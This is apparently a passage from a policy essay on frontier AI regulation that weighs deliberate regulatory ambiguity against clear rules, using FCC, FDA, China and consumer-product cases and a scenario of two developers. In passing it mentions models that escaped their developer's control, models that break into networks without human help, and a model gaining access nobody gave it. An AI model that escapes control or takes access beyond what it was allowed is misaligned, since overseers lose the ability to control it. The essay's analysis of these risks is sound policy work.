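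One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled in less than a month and agreed to pay $15,000.

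Powell's speech was informal but specific. Wu describes threats as having "the direct goal of specifying desired behavior". His essay therefore supports the premises about ignorance and premature rules, but it gives little support to a regulator that announces only that it is monitoring the situation, because that regulator hasn't asked for anything or warned of anything.

### What regulators don't know

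The premise about ignorance is largely true. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the dangerous properties that models might develop as "murky and contested". Researchers disagree about how to measure them and which results should cause alarm.

Brito objects that a regulator who knows too little to write a rule also knows too little to make a threat. Threats that work change how firms behave, so a mistaken one does damage. He also rejects Wu's view that an agency must either make law or ignore the industry, because it can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin a rulemaking and drop it if the evidence is weak.

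Wu can reply that a mistaken threat does less harm than a mistaken rule because a threat is easier to withdraw. Brito answers that Wu cites no evidence for this. He adds that, to protect their reputations, officials may refuse to back down, but he also has no evidence on how often they refuse.

Brito's objection is stronger against deliberate ambiguity than against Wu's threats. A regulator that knows too little to write a detailed rule has good reason not to write one, but it can still tell developers that it hasn't decided what to require, which test results worry it, and what evidence would let it decide. Its ignorance doesn't justify hiding this from them.

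### Rules that go out of date, and vagueness that lasts

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows why early rules are risky. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI soon released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason before answering, so their abilities depended less on the computing power used in training.

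The threshold was also harder to apply than it looked. Lawmakers would have had to decide whether the total should include computing power that a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a training run that failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such choices to keep their models just under the threshold.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that governments rushing to regulate new technology may give up the durability and generality of good law. Generality here means that the law treats everyone alike, "politically favored or not", so private hints to individual developers also fall short of that standard.

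Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, answers Wu with a case in which an informal policy itself became fixed. He argues that threats can harden into weak defaults, and that the agency often acts only after a tragedy or other massive failure. Companies design products around what the agency has tolerated, and the longer they do so, the harder it is to make them change.

His case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which drafted a policy in 1989 on when it would regulate software as a medical device. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), the use of medical software then grew exponentially and the products became more varied and complex. The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005 without issuing a general policy to replace it. Lawyers wrote in *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical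 Apps'* (BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report) that the withdrawal left the industry "somewhat in the dark".

The FDA still has this problem. Former FDA official Tala Fakhouri says the agency needs to update or remove much of its older guidance on software (STAT, *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, 2026).

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) found that after the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices, companies developed more and better technologies, and severe adverse events did not increase. A defender of light regulation could cite this as evidence that outdated guidance is not disastrous. But these were established types of device, and Rogers thinks technical standards and the threat of lawsuits may have taken over the role of FDA review. The results support flexible rules where there are other firm constraints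 on companies, but they don't show that companies behave well when they can't tell what the agency expects.

Cortez prefers the FCC's approach because the FCC later turned its threats into binding rules, but even that took six years. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law the FCC had relied on did not give it power over Comcast's internet service, and the FCC adopted formal rules later that year. A frontier AI regulator on the same timetable would finish long after the models it was worried about were obsolete.

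The risk of gaming justifies keeping test questions secret. Regulators can also keep inspection dates secret, and the students in Jerusalem took fewer risks when they were less sure of being caught. But a regulator can do both while stating plainly what a developer must do if its model fails.

### Two developers and one reply

In the economic models, uncertainty makes firms more careful only when the expected penalty is already large. But regulators have often changed companies' conduct without using formal powers. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) reviews research on threats to regulate and finds that they have affected electricity prices, banks' interest rates and the chemicals that Swedish textile companies use. In these cases the companies seem to have known roughly what officials wanted, so the research is better evidence that threats work than that ambiguity does.

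Suppose developers A and B each finish a new model. In the same test, each model breaks into a well-defended computer network without human help in six attempts out of twenty. Both companies report the result, and the regulator tells both that it has noted the result and will continue to monitor the situation.

A's lawyers reason that the regulator knew the facts, could have objected and didn't. A releases its model two weeks later. B's lawyers reason that regulators don't usually announce that they are watching something harmless, so B holds its model back for three months to build safeguards.

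Both readings are reasonable, but the facts are the same for both companies, so the reply has misled at least one of them. If the models are too dangerous to release without more safeguards, A has exposed the public to that danger. If they aren't, B is losing three months of sales unnecessarily.

B may not stay cautious either. Suppose B initially thinks an early release carries a 40% chance of a $300 million penalty, an expected cost of $120 million. Waiting costs only $10 million a month while no rival is on the market, so B waits. Six weeks later, A has been selling its model for a month and the regulator has done nothing. B lowers its estimate of the chance to 15%, which cuts the expected cost to $45 million. Waiting now costs $50 million a month because customers are leaving for A. The remaining six weeks would therefore cost $75 million, so B releases its model with the safeguards unfinished.

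A study of average behaviour would miss this danger. If one release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the public's safety depends on the least cautious developer. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of reading the reply as permission, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. Real developers watch each other and hire the same law firms, so their decisions aren't independent. That makes it less likely that any of them goes ahead, but more likely that all of them do.

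Deliberate ambiguity can protect against a regulator's mistakes. If a regulator gives a clear answer that is wrong, every developer may make the same mistake, whereas an ambiguous answer leaves some of them holding back. But if one dangerous release is enough to cause the harm, ambiguity prevents it only when every developer holds back. Suppose there are five developers and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing when the answer is ambiguous. Ambiguity is then safer only if a clear answer would wrongly permit release more than 67% of the time. If each developer's chance of releasing is 2%, the threshold falls to about 10%. Deliberate ambiguity therefore makes sense when developers are uniformly cautious or the regulator's judgment is very poor. A regulator is unlikely to know that all developers are that cautious, or to admit that its own judgment is that poor.

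Both calculations assume that the danger begins with public release. A and B might each have connected their models to their own code on the day of the test, and neither would have thought that a promise to monitor meant it had to stop.

### Ambiguity and experiment in China

The Chinese government has often used ambiguity to learn. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang used software to classify by keyword 4,923 directives that China's top government and Communist Party bodies issued between 1978 and 2017.

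| Type of directive | Purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Leaves unclear what officials may do, or encourages them to experiment | 23% |
| Black | Clearly endorses a practice | 20% |
| Red | Clearly forbids a practice or sets a strict limit | 14% |
| Neutral | Handles routine matters | 43% |

Among non-routine directives, clear ones outnumbered ambiguous ones by about three to two. Ambiguous directives were most common in new industries, such as e-commerce and AI, where they made up 59% of non-routine directives. This matches Wu's view that informal methods suit new technologies. Clear prohibitions were most common in public security, finance and land management.

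Ang's main example is rural industry. In 1979 a directive neither endorsed nor prohibited enterprises owned collectively by rural communities, and told local governments to look for solutions that suited local conditions. Some officials cautiously tried such enterprises, which did well. In 1984 a second directive clearly endorsed them, and their number then rose sharply across the country. Ang concludes that ambiguity works only when combined with clear endorsements and clear limits.

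Her data measure the wording of directives, not their results, so they can't show that ambiguous directives led to better policies. The comparison with AI is also loose. China's leaders were writing to officials whose careers they controlled, and they often openly invited those officials to experiment. If a rural factory failed, the damage was mostly local. A regulator that promises to monitor a frontier model hasn't said whether it wants an experiment, and the damage from a failure could spread worldwide.

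Ang also describes how Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign made many officials so afraid that they preferred doing nothing to taking risks, even though ambiguous directives were most common under him. This points to a conflict between the last two premises of the argument for ambiguity. If uncertainty makes developers hold back, the regulator has fewer releases to learn from, but if it doesn't, the public bears the risk while the regulator learns. A regulator can avoid this choice by learning from pre-release tests, but then it needs a clear rule requiring developers to share the results.

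A rule can be clear even if officials expect to revise it. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, want agencies to treat regulation as a way of discovering what they don't know. They borrow an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, who imagined traffic lights that adjust their timing each morning to the previous day's traffic. The first timings are poor, but they improve as the system records its errors, and drivers can always tell whether a light is red.

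### Whether a regulator can act in time

A regulator that puts off a decision keeps its options open, but a developer can close them. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can restrict or withdraw the model later. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the company nor the regulator can get every copy back. An agency can retract a threat, as Wu says, but that doesn't help if its mistake was letting a company release the weights of a dangerous model.

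The case for waiting is much stronger when a company can undo the harm, such as poor financial advice from a chatbot, because the regulator can use the complaints to write a better rule. A regulator could therefore reasonably leave its view of such a product open for a while and still be firm about models that can attack computer networks.

Speed is another difficulty. *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* (McCarty, 2022) reports that the FDA took six years and two drafts to finish its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, counting from the law that prompted it. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. If a regulator needs nine months to review a model and its developer releases a new one every four months, the developer will have released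 two successors by the time the review ends.

Officials can move much faster when they are alarmed. The US government did so when it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, but that model was already public. Regulators are likely to be slower still with models that companies use only internally, since even OpenAI says it found out only from Hugging Face that its models had escaped. Regulators who plan to learn first and act later therefore depend on information they don't reliably receive.

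### Who can challenge a threat

Brito also objects that threats let an agency avoid publishing a draft, considering comments and defending the result in court, as it usually must when it makes a rule. This objection would stand even if all four premises were true. Wu answers that a company can refuse to comply, which forces the agency to take formal action.

Brito uses the case of Buckyballs to show that this check can fail. Buckyballs were sets of small, powerful magnets that Maxfield & Oberton sold as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told companies to stop selling such magnets, and eleven agreed. Maxfield & Oberton refused, so officials contacted its retailers and suggested that they remove the product. Amazon and other large retailers did. The company closed in December, before any judge had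 decided whether its product was unsafe and before the commission had finished writing a rule to ban it.

Brito relies heavily on the chief executive's account and gives the children's injuries little weight. He calculates about one injury for every 100,000 sets, but a parent might reasonably think that a desk toy does not justify surgery on a child. His point about procedure is still sound. The retailers had little reason to fight for someone else's product, so the company's right to resist was almost worthless. A frontier developer could be in a similar position if officials pressured the cloud companies that run its models.

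Publicity alone doesn't solve the problem. Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, examines FCC chairman Brendan Carr's threats against television broadcasters, which led to the temporary removal of Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show. The threats were public, and Reid considers them unlawful, yet he found that the law offered little remedy. He proposes requiring companies that carry other people's speech to refuse unlawful demands.

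Álvarez Ugarte is more sympathetic to informal pressure, which he sees as a normal part of policymaking. He worries most about private contacts between officials and companies, and proposes making their routine communications more transparent. This would help with frontier AI, where a few large developers talk to officials regularly and small ones mostly don't. But companies might disclose less about dangerous test results if they expected publication. A regulator could publish its requests immediately and withhold the technical details.

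Ambiguity makes it harder to hold regulators accountable. A company that receives a clear demand can publish it, ask a judge to review it or complain to a legislator. If an official only hints, the company first has to prove there was a demand.

### Clearer signals that keep regulators flexible

A regulator can give developers more information without committing itself to a permanent rule. Each way of doing so would have given A and B useful information, but each has a drawback.

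| Signal | What A and B would have learned | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Express denial of approval | The reply is not permission | Regulators can add it to every statement, so it reveals little about whether they object |
| Date for a decision | How long the uncertainty will last | If the regulator misses the date, firms will trust the next one less |
| Stated triggers for action | Which results or events will make the regulator step in | Developers can aim just below a trigger, and triggers go out of date |
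| Published list of open questions | What the regulator hasn't decided | Firms also learn where enforcement is unlikely |
| Temporary rule that expires | What they must do until a fixed date | Firms may stall until it lapses, and protection ends if nobody renews it |
| Clear duty to report, flexible duty to mitigate | What they must disclose, though not which safeguards will be enough | Developers may avoid tests with results they would have to report |

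A disclaimer of approval is the easiest of these to provide, and regulators should include one whenever they haven't approved a practice. It might have discouraged the Cologne judges from giving so much weight to the Irish authority's statement. But Meta went ahead in Britain despite the ICO's disclaimer. With a disclaimer, A would lose an excuse for releasing the model early but would still have a commercial reason to do so.

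A deadline for a decision helps only if everyone knows what happens when the regulator misses it. Treating a missed deadline as approval would be too risky for dangerous models. But if release remains prohibited, a slow regulator can block a harmless model indefinitely. The regulator also needs a statute that gives it the power to prohibit release. A compromise is to allow the regulator one short extension, with published reasons, and then let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

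Regulators sometimes miss the dates they set. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA reneged on its promise to take a risk-based approach*, the FDA promised guidance that would separate high-risk from low-risk software for doctors, and listed a draft among its top priorities for 2015 and 2016. The final guidance did not arrive until 2022, and the article, written by a critic of the agency, argues that the guidance broke the promise. A regulator should therefore set dates for narrow decisions, such as whether a company may release a particular model, and avoid promising a whole policy by a certain month.

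Triggers are easier to game if they measure something that has little to do with danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year, because spending is a steadier guide than the computing power behind one model. Spending can determine which companies a law covers, but not when the regulator should act. A test result or an event, such as a model breaking into a network or gaining access that nobody gave it, would be a better trigger for action. The regulator could set the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous, though this would cause some false alarms. It could also say that it may act on dangers that are not on its list of triggers. This would leave some uncertainty, but A could no longer treat a result on the list as acceptable.

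A list of open questions is risky on its own. If the regulator announces only that it hasn't decided whether internal use of a model needs outside testing, a bold developer will go ahead without the testing. Each question therefore needs an interim instruction, such as keeping the model away from the company's own code until the regulator decides. Someone also has to remove questions once the regulator has answered them. Fakhouri thinks the FDA has neglected this task with its older guidance.

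Temporary rules address the inertia that Cortez describes, and he recommends that agencies experiment with the timing of their rules. For example, a rule that expires after 18 months might prohibit the release of any model that can break into a defended network until outside testers have checked its safeguards. Officials would have to look at the evidence again before renewing the rule. Hurwitz and Manne warn that courts in the United States might find a rule arbitrary if the agency admits that it rests on uncertain information, and that a rule that changes automatically might violate firms' right to due process. Congress would probably also have to give agencies wider powers than they have now.

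A duty to report would give regulators what they lack most, which is information. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. A rule could require developers to report specified test results within a few days, including results for models they use only internally, but leave them free to choose their safeguards. The rule would also have to require certain tests at fixed intervals, so that developers couldn't avoid bad results by not testing. As in a sandbox, protection from fines would make honest reports more likely.

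The flexible half of this arrangement can still fail if A installs a weak filter, announces that it has reduced the risk and releases its model the next day. Cortez's later article *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes the agency's experiments with shifting its scrutiny of digital health from before release to after, and from individual products to the firms that make them. Checking firms makes sense for frontier developers because their models change so often, but checking only after release would be too late for a model that can attack computer networks. The regulator would need a short period before such a model's release in which to reject inadequate safeguards. A and B could then choose different safeguards for the same danger, but neither could profit from releasing its model while the other waited for an answer.
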